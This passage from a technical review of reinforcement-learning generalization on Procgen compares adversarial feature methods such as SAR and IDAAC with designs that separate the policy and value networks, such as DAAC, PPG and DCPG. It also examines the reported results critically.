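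Discriminators generally rely on whatever difference is easiest to detect. In imitation learning, a discriminator is meant to distinguish an expert's play from the agent's. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) describes how, in generated games, it tends to recognize the levels in the expert's recordings instead of the expert's behavior. The paper proposes training the discriminator only on levels that the expert played.

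A level classifier could rely on an unintended cue, such as how far the agent gets in each level. If the agent always dies early in level 12 but finishes level 40, the classifier can rule out level 12 from an image of the goal. Training the encoder to hide this difference would make the goal harder to recognize. In IDAAC, Raileanu and Fergus avoid level labels by comparing time steps instead.

### Adversaries that change the style

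Other methods need no labels because their adversary alters the image or its features and tries to change the policy's actions. In Lee and colleagues' own method, style-agnostic reinforcement learning (SAR), "style" means the average and spread of each channel of the encoder's feature map, which partly reflect colors and textures. A generator network replaces them with new values:

$$z_{\text{adv}}=\gamma_{\text{adv}}(z)\,\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\beta_{\text{adv}}(z)$$

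Here μ and σ are the original average and spread, and γ_adv and β_adv are the generator's outputs. The generator learns to increase the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities before and after the style change, and the policy learns to reduce it. This allows the features to identify the level, as long as changing the style does not change the actions.

SAR had the best average rank in the eight-game comparison, 2.9, but it is unclear how much its adversary helped. In a separate analysis of StarPilot, SAR scored 28.92 ± 4.60 with the adversarial loss and 27.44 ± 2.59 without it, compared with 27.09 ± 0.83 for PPO. SAR also did poorly on some robot tasks without distractions. On one walking task it scored 325, while DrQ scored 930 and plain SAC scored 373. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra loss terms may hurt when there are no distractions to ignore, and that the training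 images may have had too few styles.

*Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2023) presents a method that changes the images themselves. It groups observations into clusters by appearance, and a generator learns to redraw an image from one cluster in the style of another so that the policy's actions change. To preserve the content, the generator must also be able to turn the result back into the original. The method scored higher than PPO and a data augmentation method in many Procgen games. It assumes that the correct action stays the same after an image is redrawn, which could be false if the clusters differ in layout as well as style.

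*Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a discriminator to compare a lightly altered and a heavily altered version of the same image. Both versions show the same state, so the encoder can make their features match without discarding information the agent needs. However, the encoder becomes invariant only to the alterations the researchers chose, which may not resemble the differences between levels. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the classifier with a second agent.

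### Balancing the losses

Adversarial methods train two networks on opposing objectives, and the results depend on the networks' sizes, their learning speeds and the weight of each loss. A classifier that learns too slowly puts little pressure on the encoder to remove level or domain information, while one that learns too fast makes the reversed gradient vanish. If the adversarial loss has too much weight, the encoder discards useful features.

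The best weight can also differ greatly from game to game. Lee and colleagues tuned the weight of SAR's adversarial loss and chose 0.1 for StarPilot, Jumper and CoinRun, 0.01 for Climber, Ninja and BigFish, and 0.001 for Maze and Dodgeball. They used a weight of 0.9 for DARL in all eight games, so their comparison may understate how well DARL performs when tuned.

Recent evidence from speech recognition shows how much harm a poorly matched adversary can do. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, trained emotion classifiers on one collection of recordings and adapted them to another without using its labels. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the new collection, compared with no adaptation:

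| Method | Same language, 6 pairs of collections | Different languages, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | −0.1 points | −8.2 points |
| Discriminator that also uses the emotion classifier's output | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| No separate discriminator | +7.3 | +5.0 |

DANN, which uses gradient reversal as DARL does, improved only 2 of the 12 adaptations between languages and lowered accuracy by 25.6 points in the worst case. The most successful method uses the emotion classifier as the adversary. It compares how confident and varied the classifier's predictions are in the two collections, and the encoder learns to remove the difference. A policy could play the same role in a game, but levels may legitimately require different mixtures of actions, and the speech experiments don't test that case.

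Most remedies adjust the timing of adversarial training. *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (2025) calls DANN training "inherently unstable". It keeps the adversarial loss off during a warm-up period, then gradually raises its weight. It also lists stopping the domain classifier's training early and balancing the number of examples from each domain as remedies. *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026) tried several schedules, including DARL's, and chose a quadratic ramp. Halfway through training, the quadratic ramp's reversal strength is 0.25, compared with 0.99 for DARL's.

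*ALIGN* (2026), a method for decoding speech from brain signals, sets the overall weight of the domain loss separately from the strength of the gradient reversal, and varies only the reversal strength during training. Early in training, the classifier can then learn at full speed while the reversed gradient has little effect on the encoder. DARL's β and λ can be separated in the same way.

Lee and colleagues found some support on Procgen for a warm-up before applying the adversarial loss. They trained SAR for 50 million steps and turned on the loss either at the start or halfway through. The late start gave a higher average score in seven of the eight games. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each game had only three runs and the spread was as large as ±13.9 around a mean of 34.0 in StarPilot.

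Researchers still use gradient reversal for simulated robots. *MARVA* (Schenkel and Ramos, 2025) combined it with a second loss that makes the features of two masked versions of the same image more similar. On a walking task with difficult video backgrounds, the agent scored 550 ± 120 over three seeds, compared with 504 ± 33 for the method it was built on. The spread is larger than the gain, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two losses. Schenkel and Ramos also note that DARL needs several domains and careful balancing of its losses.

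In Procgen, the classifier also has less data per label. DARL kept 100,000 recent steps in memory, or about 25,000 per background if evenly divided, while a PPO batch averages about 82 frames per level and misses some levels. The classifier may learn which levels appeared recently or memorize individual frames, and the reversed gradient would pass those errors to the encoder. Storing older images separately could help, since the classifier needs only images and seeds.

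The critic also makes the balance harder to set. In DARL's robot tasks, the background has no effect on the return, so the encoder can discard it without making the critic less accurate. In generated levels, however, information about the level helps the critic predict the return, so the critic's gradient adds this information to the shared features while the reversed gradient removes it. β determines which effect is stronger.

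## Separate networks for policy and value

Raileanu and Fergus avoid the conflict between the critic's gradient and the reversed gradient by giving the critic its own network. The critic can then recognize levels without changing the policy's features.

### Two levels with the same opening

Raileanu and Fergus illustrate the problem with two levels of Ninja. In both, the agent starts in the same position relative to the bombs and the platform, and the best action is to move right. The first level has a black background and the second a blue one. A trained PPO agent finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50. It gets 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing before that, so with a discount of 0.999 the opening screens have these values:

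$$10\times0.999^{24}\approx9.76,\qquad 10\times0.999^{50}\approx9.51$$

If the encoder's features leave out the background, the critic's best prediction for both screens is the average, 9.64, which gives a squared error of about 0.016 on each. If the features include the background color, the critic can predict both values exactly. Training a shared encoder therefore favors features that encode the background. These features don't help the policy, because moving right is best in both levels, but its output layer takes the same features as input and can come to depend on them.

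The two values differ by only 2.6%. Differences in difficulty probably matter more than differences in length, because the critic predicts the current policy's return, which includes episodes where it fails. PPO scores 7.3 on Ninja's training levels, so it fails in about 27% of episodes. If it always solved one 24-step level and solved another only half the time, the opening values would be 9.76 and 4.88. Ignoring that difference would give the critic several hundred times as much squared error as ignoring the 2.6% difference.

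An agent that sees only part of a new level cannot know how long or hard the level is, so it cannot accurately predict the value of the first screen, but it can still choose the right action. Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value representation asymmetry.

The two tasks may require entirely different features, as Garcin and colleagues show with their assembly line. The policy needs a feature that indicates whether the current part is defective. Once the agent always acts correctly, the critic needs only the number of parts left to inspect, because that number determines the remaining reward. An agent that saw only this number would reject every part, since accepting a defective one ends the episode. A large enough encoder could supply both features, but one with limited capacity might drop the one the policy needs.

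### Signs of memorized values

PPO agents seem to memorize the values of their training levels. As an agent approaches the goal of a Ninja level, the true value rises almost linearly, but the screen alone doesn't show how many steps remain. Raileanu and Fergus found that the predictions of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels also rose almost linearly, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. They saw similar patterns in CoinRun, Climber and Jumper.

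In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, the predicted values of the opening screens of 200 training levels varied less from level to level when the agent had trained on more levels. An agent that could not recognize the levels would have to give similar values to similar opening screens.

In a larger experiment, they trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each game. As expected, agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen levels in most games, but their value loss (the critic's squared error) was also higher at the end of training. Across the six agents for each game, a higher value loss generally went with a higher test score. Researchers expect the reverse when an agent trains on a single level, where a more accurate critic usually means a better agent.

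The result is only a correlation, and the number of levels probably drives both trends. With the same budget of steps, an agent that trains on 10,000 levels spends a fiftieth as long on each one as an agent that trains on 200. It has less opportunity to memorize each level's value, and memorized actions also help it less. Value loss might rise in the same way with separate networks, so the experiment doesn't show that an accurate critic harms the policy. Testing that requires keeping the levels fixed and changing which parts of the network the value gradient reaches.

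### Why plain separation failed

The obvious way to separate policy and value is to run PPO with two networks and change nothing else. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) compared this version with the usual shared network on Procgen and found that sharing was critical. With separate networks, agents learned far less even on their training levels, and Raileanu and Fergus describe many of the learning curves as showing "no sign of progress".

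The usual explanation is that the policy's sparse, noisy gradient cannot train an image encoder without the denser signal from the value error. Cobbe and colleagues note that separate networks often work well when the input is a short list of numbers instead of an image, and suspect that input size explains the difference.

### Predicting advantages instead of values

To replace the missing training signal, Raileanu and Fergus gave the policy network a second output that predicts the advantage of the chosen action. In their algorithm, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), a separate value network supplies the estimates that both outputs learn from. IDAAC adds a penalty on features that reveal the order of time steps.

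With θ for the policy network and φ for the value network, DAAC maximizes the first expression and minimizes the second:

$$J_{\text{DAAC}}(\theta)=J_\pi(\theta)+\alpha_s S_\pi(\theta)-\alpha_a\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(A_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\hat A_t)^2\big],\qquad L_V(\phi)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t)^2\big]$$

J_π is PPO's clipped objective and S_π is the entropy bonus. A_θ is the predicted advantage, Â_t is its target, and V̂_t is the discounted reward the agent collected from step t onward. The weights α_s and α_a are 0.01 and 0.25. The value error appears only in L_V, so it never updates the policy's encoder.

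The advantage targets come from a standard formula called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V_\phi(s_{k+1})-V_\phi(s_k)$$

Each δ measures how much better or worse one step turned out than the critic predicted. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the δ from 14 steps later has less than half the weight of the current one, so the estimate mostly reflects the near future.

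Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent collects a standard batch of 16,384 steps, and the value network supplies the estimates for the targets.
2. The policy network makes one pass over this batch, in eight gradient steps.
3. The value network makes nine passes over the same batch, in 72 gradient steps.

A shared PPO network makes three passes for both tasks, or 24 gradient steps. Raileanu and Fergus chose DAAC's schedule by trying one, three or six passes for the policy and one, five or nine for the critic. They chose nine for the critic, the most they tried, so a higher number might have worked better.

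The advantage should depend less on the level than the value does. Suppose the agent stands still for one step at the start of each Ninja level and nothing else changes. It reaches the goal one step later, so its expected return falls by 0.1%. The advantage of standing still is about −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one, a difference of 0.0003, while the values of the two screens differ by 0.25. Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO's advantage estimates for doing nothing were very similar in the two levels.

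However, advantages also contain level information. An action that kills the agent loses the whole value of the state, so its advantage is −9.76 in the short level and −9.51 in the long one. Predicting the advantages of fatal actions exactly would require telling the levels apart, just as predicting values does. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge having no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages should improve generalization.

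### What the ablations compare

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method. Raileanu and Fergus tested two of them, with five runs per game:

| Version | Networks | Extra output on the policy network | Does value error train the policy's encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAC | Separate | Advantage | No |
| DVAC | Separate | Value | Yes |
| AAC | Shared | Advantage | Yes |

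DAAC outperformed AAC and DVAC on most games, in both training and unseen levels, and did about equally well on CaveFlyer and Maze. AAC's lower scores suggest that adding an advantage output is not enough if the value error still trains the encoder. Like DAAC, DVAC has a separate, heavily trained critic, so a better critic alone doesn't explain DAAC's higher scores. Both results support training the policy's encoder without the value error.

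The ablations did not include separate networks with no extra output, so it may be that predicting the value does harm and predicting the advantage does not help.

Raileanu and Fergus also tested whether DAAC ignores backgrounds. They redrew each of 1,000 screens from 20 training levels with ten other backgrounds. In Ninja, Jumper and Climber, DAAC's features changed less than those of a PPO agent trained on the same number of levels, but the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between the methods. They consider the result for action probabilities inconclusive because Procgen has duplicate actions, and a shift between duplicates changes the probabilities but not the behavior.

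### Phasic policy gradient

Cobbe and colleagues had already made separate networks work in another way. Their algorithm, phasic policy gradient (PPG), uses value information to train the policy's encoder, but only during occasional phases that keep the policy's behavior nearly fixed.

During the policy phase, PPG works like PPO with separate networks. The agent collects a batch, and each network makes one pass over it. PPG also stores every screen with its value target. After 32 such rounds, the auxiliary phase begins. A second output on the policy network, the auxiliary value head, learns to predict the stored targets by minimizing

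$$L_{\text{joint}}=\tfrac12\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V_{\theta}(s_t)-\hat V_t)^2\big]+\beta\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\big]$$

Here V_θ is the auxiliary head's prediction and π_θold is the policy just before the phase began. The first term trains the encoder to represent whatever predicts value. The second penalizes changes in the action probabilities, with a weight β of 1. This kind of transfer is known as distillation. The auxiliary head is used only for this transfer, since the separate value network still supplies the advantages. That network also trains further on the stored data.

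The auxiliary phase makes six passes over the data from 32 batches. In the easy Procgen setting, this is 524,288 time steps, or about 2,600 per training level, compared with 82 per level in a single batch. A run of 25 million steps can include 47 of these phases.

Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to learn faster rather than to generalize better, and they compared it with PPO over 100 million steps with up to three runs per game. PPG learned significantly faster in nearly every game. For PPG, one policy pass per batch was almost always close to best, whereas their PPO agents did best with three. They conclude that PPO benefits from extra passes only because they give its critic more training. PPG also performed better with more passes in the auxiliary phase, up to about six.

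*Phasic Policy Gradient* found that PPG did worse when auxiliary phases were frequent, and suggested that each phase disturbs the policy. But an agent that runs the phase every two rounds has only a sixteenth as much data for each phase as one that runs it every 32, so the experiment could not separate the effect of frequency from that of the amount of data. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) separated the two in tests on all 16 games, and found that frequent distillation and few value passes worked as well as the original settings, provided that the data stayed equally varied and the penalty on policy changes stayed equally strong.

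PPG also did well on generalization. The top two teams in the generalization category of the 2020 Procgen competition used variants of it, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). One of them, Gamma, recomputed the stored value targets with the latest value function and varied the data by shifting images or covering parts of them with colored rectangles. The team also stressed that tuning was important, so its ranking is only partly evidence for PPG.

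*DNA* (2022) presents a similar algorithm that does not need a large store of data. Using only the current batch, it trains the policy, then the value network, and then transfers value information to the policy network. Each phase has its own optimizer and settings because policy learning is noisier than value learning.

### Delaying the critic

*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) argues that the critic itself needs regularization. It measures how well the critic's learning carries over between screens using stiffness, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the value error for two screens. When stiffness is high, an update that improves the prediction for one screen tends to improve it for the other. When it is near zero, the network is learning each screen almost separately. When PPG agents were trained on between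 1 and 200 levels for 8 million steps each, stiffness fell in most games as the number of levels rose. Because the number of steps is fixed, adding levels leaves fewer frames from each, and the critic relies more on memorizing them.

Moon and colleagues first tried two simple remedies in PPG. One lowered the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, and the other penalized large value predictions. Both raised PPG's average scores on training and unseen levels, but the critic's predictions were still biased at the end of training.

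Their delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG) reduces memorization by updating the critic less often and with more data. It goes back to one shared network and uses PPG's two phases. In the policy phase, the policy learns from each new batch while a penalty holds the value predictions at their old level:

$$C_V(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V_\theta(s_t)-V_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(s_t))^2\big]$$

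After 32 batches, DCPG trains the value output on all the stored data, while a KL penalty keeps the policy from changing much. Because the agent improves between these value updates, the critic's predictions early in training are lower than the true values. This gap closes later in training in most games, so the regularization fades. DCPG's critic also had higher stiffness than PPG's in 12 of the 16 games, regardless of the number of training levels.

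The table gives PPO-normalized scores over ten runs. Each score is the method's return divided by PPO's return on the same game, averaged over the 16 games and expressed as a percentage.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 ± 2.5 | 100.0 ± 3.1 |
| DAAC | 104.4 ± 4.1 | 136.7 ± 7.6 |
| PPG | 136.7 ± 4.4 | 160.3 ± 6.3 |
| DCPG with an extra critic | 147.5 ± 1.9 | 174.4 ± 4.9 |
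| DCPG | 148.9 ± 4.3 | 184.5 ± 5.2 |
| DCPG with dynamics prediction | 152.7 ± 4.4 | 202.2 ± 10.2 |

The version with an extra critic computes advantages with a separate, promptly updated value network and uses the delayed one only to train features. It closes more than half of the performance gap between PPG and DCPG on unseen levels, so much of the gain seems to come from better features for the policy.

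DCPG leads PPG by 24 points on unseen levels, but BigFish and Dodgeball account for more than 22 of them. PPO scores only 3.4 and 1.9 in those games, so modest improvements become large percentages when scores are divided by PPO's. DCPG beat PPG in nine games, did worse in six and tied in one. Moon and colleagues also report significant improvements when scores are rescaled by each game's minimum and maximum, so the lead does not depend entirely on dividing by PPO's scores.

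The last row adds a discriminator that predicts whether a given action could have led from one screen to the next. A simpler discriminator, trained only to recognize false next screens, can mostly ignore the action and rely on whether the two screens are close together in time. In BigFish, it accepted an average of 7.05 of the 8 wrong actions. The full version, which is also trained on true pairs of screens with false actions, accepted only 0.74.

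DAAC's score in this table is much lower than the 162.3 Raileanu and Fergus reported. They describe using one set of hyperparameters for all games, and the notes to their code list a shared set as the default. Moon and colleagues ran that code with the same settings and concluded that some games need different ones to reproduce the original results. Most of the gap comes from Plunder, where their DAAC agents scored 5.6 instead of 20.7.

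### Do value gradients help or hurt?

DAAC and PPG seem to rest on opposite principles. DAAC blocks every value gradient from the policy's encoder, and the DVAC ablation suggests that letting them in does harm. PPG trains that encoder on value targets at length and still generalizes much better than PPO. With the standard easy settings, the amounts over 32 batches are:

| Method | Gradient steps in which value error trains the policy's encoder | Time steps in the data for each pass |
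|---|---|---|
| DAAC | 0 | – |
| PPO, shared network | 768 | 16,384 |
| PPG and DCPG | 3,072 | 524,288 |

If value gradients were simply harmful, PPG and DCPG should do worse than PPO. Direct comparisons of PPG and DAAC are inconclusive. In Raileanu and Fergus's experiments, PPG scored higher than DAAC on training levels (144.5 against 131.0) but lower on unseen ones (152.2 against 162.3), which fits the theory that value gradients cause overfitting. Moon and colleagues, however, found that PPG did better on both training and unseen levels.

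Garcin and colleagues offered a resolution in 2025. They divide the information that features Z carry about the return V into two parts, with L for the identity of the level:

$$I(Z;V)=\underbrace{I(Z;V\mid L)}_{\text{the same kind in every level}}+\underbrace{I(Z;L)-I(Z;L\mid V)}_{\text{specific to levels}}$$

In Ninja, for example, the value rises as the agent nears the goal in every level, so features that encode the distance to the goal would help on new levels too. A link between blue backgrounds and low values would be specific to the training levels. Value training can teach the encoder either kind of feature.

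They then repeated an experiment from *PPG Reloaded*, varying the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase while keeping the number of gradient updates fixed. The additional updates accounted for most of the increase in level information, but performance improved only when the updates used large and varied batches. Garcin and colleagues conclude that such batches help the policy by transferring value information that doesn't depend on the level.

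The explanation is plausible because a single PPO batch contains few episodes from each level, and an encoder can reduce the value error on that batch by fitting those particular episodes. PPG stores many more episodes per level, collected by 32 successive versions of the policy, so features that predict value in general are more likely to reduce the error.

Other results from the same experiments also suggest this. Training the encoder to predict the game's dynamics helped PPG and DCPG, which use large batches, but not PPO. Altering the training images, which adds variety directly, helped all three. Garcin and colleagues hypothesize that the policy benefits from level-independent information about almost any quantity, and that the choice of quantity matters less.

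The experiments used custom versions of PPG and DCPG. On unseen levels, the custom PPG scored about 10% higher than the original and the custom DCPG about 10% lower, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the two algorithms. These differences matter less for comparisons of batch sizes within one algorithm.

### Is the advantage output necessary?

Garcin and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the DAAC ablations, testing separate policy and value networks with and without advantage prediction. Their decoupled PPO has no extra output and follows DAAC's schedule of one pass for the policy and nine for the critic. It scored higher than PPO with a shared network on both training and unseen levels. Adding advantage prediction with DAAC's weight had "no noticeable impact".

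This fits the DVAC result. If predicting values from small batches is harmful and predicting advantages is not, DAAC should beat DVAC even though its extra output contributes nothing. DAAC's gains would then come from separating the networks and training the critic more.

This result fits less well with the failure of plain separation in 2020. The training schedule may explain part of the difference, since Cobbe and colleagues themselves found that the policy needs only one pass over the data and the critic needs more. The two experiments also used different code and ran for different lengths, 100 million and 25 million steps.

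Advantage prediction did matter in one combination, with an objective called MICo that arranges features so that the distance between two screens reflects the difference in their values. Garcin and colleagues found that applying MICo only to the critic lowered performance, but that performance rose sharply when the policy network also predicted advantages.

They explain this by the influence a separate critic still has on the agent. The critic's predictions determine the advantages, which determine how the policy changes and therefore which screens the agent visits. In most of their experiments, this led the agent to collect data with more of the information that the critic's objective favored. Predicting advantages may have counteracted that bias. Separate networks stop value gradients from reaching the policy's encoder, but they don't make the policy independent of the critic.

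### Network size and cost

Using two networks roughly doubles the number of parameters, so the gains could come from the larger model size. To check this, Garcin and colleagues trained shared and decoupled PPO agents with 0.6 million to 4.8 million parameters. A decoupled agent outperformed a shared agent that had four times as many parameters. Extra capacity therefore doesn't explain the gain, and neither does the shared encoder being too small to hold both kinds of features.

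However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of separation, because in their standard settings the decoupled critic is trained for nine passes over each batch and the shared network for three. A shared network cannot be trained for different numbers of passes on its two tasks without further changes, so the more flexible schedule is a benefit of decoupling, but a different one from protecting the policy's features.

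Separate training phases can provide much of the same benefit within one network. Cobbe and colleagues built a single-network version of PPG that blocks the value gradient from reaching the shared encoder during the policy phase and lets it through during the auxiliary phase. This version performed almost as well as the two-network version. DCPG also uses one network and did better than its variant with an extra critic.

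Distillation can require a lot of computation. Garcin and colleagues estimate that PPG with two networks takes four to six times as long to run as shared PPO, although *PPG Reloaded* reports that PPG can keep its performance while using about as much computation as PPO.

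## Hiding the order of time steps: the adversary in IDAAC

Keeping the value gradient out of the policy's encoder removes one reason for the encoder to recognize levels. It can still learn to recognize them, because memorizing levels also raises the policy's training score. Raileanu and Fergus therefore added an adversary to DAAC and called the result IDAAC, with the I for "invariant". A discriminator takes the policy encoder's features for two screens from the same episode and estimates the probability that the first screen came earlier. The encoder learns features that keep this estimate near one half.

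### The two losses

Let f_i and f_j be the features of two screens from one episode, and let D(f_i, f_j) be the discriminator's probability that screen *i* came before screen *j*. The encoder's loss is

$$L_E(\theta)=-\tfrac12\ln D(f_i,f_j)-\tfrac12\ln\big[1-D(f_i,f_j)\big]$$

This loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when D is one half. It rises to 1.20 when the discriminator is 90% sure and 2.31 when it is 99% sure, whether or not the discriminator is right. The encoder therefore gains nothing by making the discriminator confidently wrong, whereas it can under gradient reversal, which is a weakness of that method.

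Raileanu and Fergus describe this as maximizing the discriminator's entropy, but the formula differs slightly from entropy and probably works better. Like the equal-probability objective that Li and colleagues tried in DARL, it keeps a large gradient when the discriminator is confident. When the discriminator is 99% sure, the gradient with respect to its pre-sigmoid output has a magnitude of 0.49, compared with about 0.05 for entropy.

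IDAAC subtracts this loss from DAAC's objective for the policy network:

$$J_{\text{IDAAC}}(\theta)=J_{\text{DAAC}}(\theta)-\alpha_i L_E(\theta)$$

The weight α_i is 0.001 on Procgen. The discriminator trains alongside the policy network, and the separate value network trains as before, with no adversary.

The discriminator needs a loss that rewards correct answers. If screen *i* is the earlier one, a suitable loss presents the pair in both orders:

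$$L_D(\psi)=-\ln D(f_i,f_j)-\ln\big[1-D(f_j,f_i)\big]$$

Here ψ denotes the discriminator's parameters. A discriminator that assigns probability 0.9 to the correct answer in both orders has a loss of 0.21, compared with 1.39 for one that always outputs 0.5.

However, the equation that Raileanu and Fergus print has D(f_i, f_j) in both terms. That makes L_D exactly twice L_E, so the two networks would minimize the same quantity instead of competing. The discriminator's loss would be lowest if it output 0.5 for every pair, and a correct answer with 90% confidence would raise that loss from 1.39 to 2.41. Once the discriminator had learned to ignore its input, it would pass no gradient to the encoder.

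This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes a discriminator that learns to predict which screen came first. If the experiment code had the same mistake, IDAAC would be almost the same algorithm as DAAC.

### From time order to level identity

The number of remaining steps falls as an episode goes on, so features that encode this number would reveal which of two screens came first. Levels differ in length, and the agent often sees only part of a level, so it generally has to recognize the level to know how many steps remain. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that features that don't reveal the order cannot encode the number of remaining steps, and should therefore depend less on the level.

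The conclusion doesn't follow, because an encoder can minimize L_E and still identify the level. Suppose the encoder outputs only the level's seed. All screens in an episode then have identical features, so no discriminator can put them in order and L_E is at its minimum. But the features identify the level perfectly, and the level information is ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. The features could also encode a background color that stays the same throughout a level, or the level's total length, without helping the discriminator. The total length is enough for the critic to predict the value of the first screen if the agent always succeeds.

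Hiding the order doesn't guarantee that the number of steps remaining is hidden, either. Suppose an episode lasts 24 steps and the features show only how far a screen is from the midpoint. A screen at distance 10 comes from step 2 or step 22, and one at distance 4 comes from step 8 or step 16. The first screen is earlier in two of the four combinations, so the discriminator can do no better than chance, even though the features narrow the number of steps remaining to two possibilities. An encoder is unlikely to learn this code, but the example contradicts the claim that hiding the order removes all information about the steps remaining.

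The penalty also applies to features that the policy needs and that have little to do with the level, if they reveal the order of time steps. In CoinRun, the coin usually comes into view near the end of an episode, so seeing it suggests that the screen is a late one. In BigFish, the player's fish grows as it eats, so its size also suggests how late the screen is, and the policy needs to know the size to tell which other fish it can safely attack.

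| What the features encode | Reveals the order? | Identifies the level? | Useful to the policy on new levels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant background color | No | Partly | No |
| The level's total length | No | Partly | No |
| Scenery that appears at one point in one level | Yes, if the discriminator has learned where it appears | Yes | No |
| A timer on the screen | Yes | Not by itself | Sometimes |
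| The coin coming into view in CoinRun | Usually | Hardly | Yes |
| The size of the player's fish in BigFish | Usually | Hardly | Yes |

The penalty is most likely to reduce memorization when the scenery changes within a level. Raileanu and Fergus point out that the background can vary this way, so each screen may show a slightly different pattern. An agent could learn that a certain patch of scenery means it is 15 steps into a particular level, and what to do there. A discriminator that had learned the same association could use it to order the screens, so the penalty would encourage the encoder to discard the patch. It would also discourage an encoder from representing the clock in the Sonic experiments, where an agent chose its actions from the scoreboard alone.

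IDAAC's discriminator compares screens only from the same level, so it is not a level classifier, though descriptions of the method often suggest otherwise. The IDAAC paper describes the features as invariant to the "environment instance", its term for a level, and Zisselman and colleagues write that the adversarial loss enforces "invariance to spurious features". The conference slides by Raileanu and Fergus use a more accurate phrase, "invariant to the episode step".

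The paper cites similar work on video by Denton and Birodkar (2017), *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video*. They train a discriminator to predict whether two frames come from the same video, and train one of their encoders to keep that prediction uncertain. Applied to games, this design would directly target level identity, much as ADFS does. IDAAC keeps the form of the encoder's loss, but its discriminator predicts the order of two observations instead.

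### How much the adversary adds

Raileanu and Fergus compared the two algorithms on all 16 Procgen games, with ten runs each. These are the published PPO-normalized scores:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| DAAC, without the adversary | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC, with the adversary | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

The adversary adds 1.4 points on unseen levels, about half the standard error of the difference. IDAAC leads PPO by 63.7 points, and DAAC leads it by 62.3 without the adversary. The adversary also raises the score on training levels by 1.2 points, so there is little evidence that it improves generalization specifically.

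The results for individual games are somewhat more favorable. With the adversary, the mean score on unseen levels was higher in 12 games, lower in three and unchanged in Ninja. If the adversary had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The table shows the games with the largest changes in points, along with Ninja and Jumper:

| Game | DAAC, unseen levels | IDAAC, unseen levels | Change on unseen levels | Change on training levels |
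|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 20.7 ± 3.3 | 23.3 ± 1.4 | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| Miner | 8.6 ± 0.9 | 9.5 ± 0.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| BigFish | 17.8 ± 1.4 | 18.5 ± 1.2 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Ninja | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Jumper | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 6.3 ± 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| FruitBot | 28.6 ± 0.6 | 27.9 ± 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

Miner fits the theory best, because its score rose mainly on unseen levels. In Plunder, most of the gain also appears on the training levels, so the agent seems to have learned the game better overall. The largest loss was in FruitBot, at only about 2% of its score.

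The published averages don't match the scores for individual games. Expressing each game's mean as a percentage of PPO's mean and averaging over the 16 games gives about 169 for DAAC and 176 for IDAAC, and rounding is too small to explain the discrepancy. By this calculation, the adversary adds about 7 points, roughly three times the standard error. About 3 of those points come from Plunder alone.

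The Plunder result is weak evidence for such a conclusion. DAAC scored only 5.6 on that game when Moon and colleagues reran it, so the choice of settings can affect the score far more than the adversary does.

The adversary probably helps a little, but even 7 points is small compared with the gain from DAAC.

### The smallest weight worked best

Raileanu and Fergus tried weights of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the adversarial loss. The smallest worked best overall on Procgen, and an even smaller one might have done better. A weight of zero would turn IDAAC into DAAC, so the best weight was the one closest to having no adversary. If they chose it using the same scores they used to evaluate the adversary, picking the best of six could also have made the adversary look slightly more useful than it is.

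With a weight of 0.001, the penalty is a very small part of the objective. Changing the discriminator from 99% sure to undecided improves the objective by only 0.0016. Raising the policy's entropy by 0.16 nats, about 6% of the maximum for 15 actions, would add as much through the entropy bonus. This is only a rough guide to the penalty's influence, because the gradients also depend on how sharply the discriminator responds to the features.

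The small weight may explain why performance on BigFish did not suffer even though the size of the player's fish reveals the order of time steps: the encoder could keep this information and incur only a small penalty. But it could also keep cues that identify levels, so a penalty too weak to damage useful features may also fail to remove many harmful ones.

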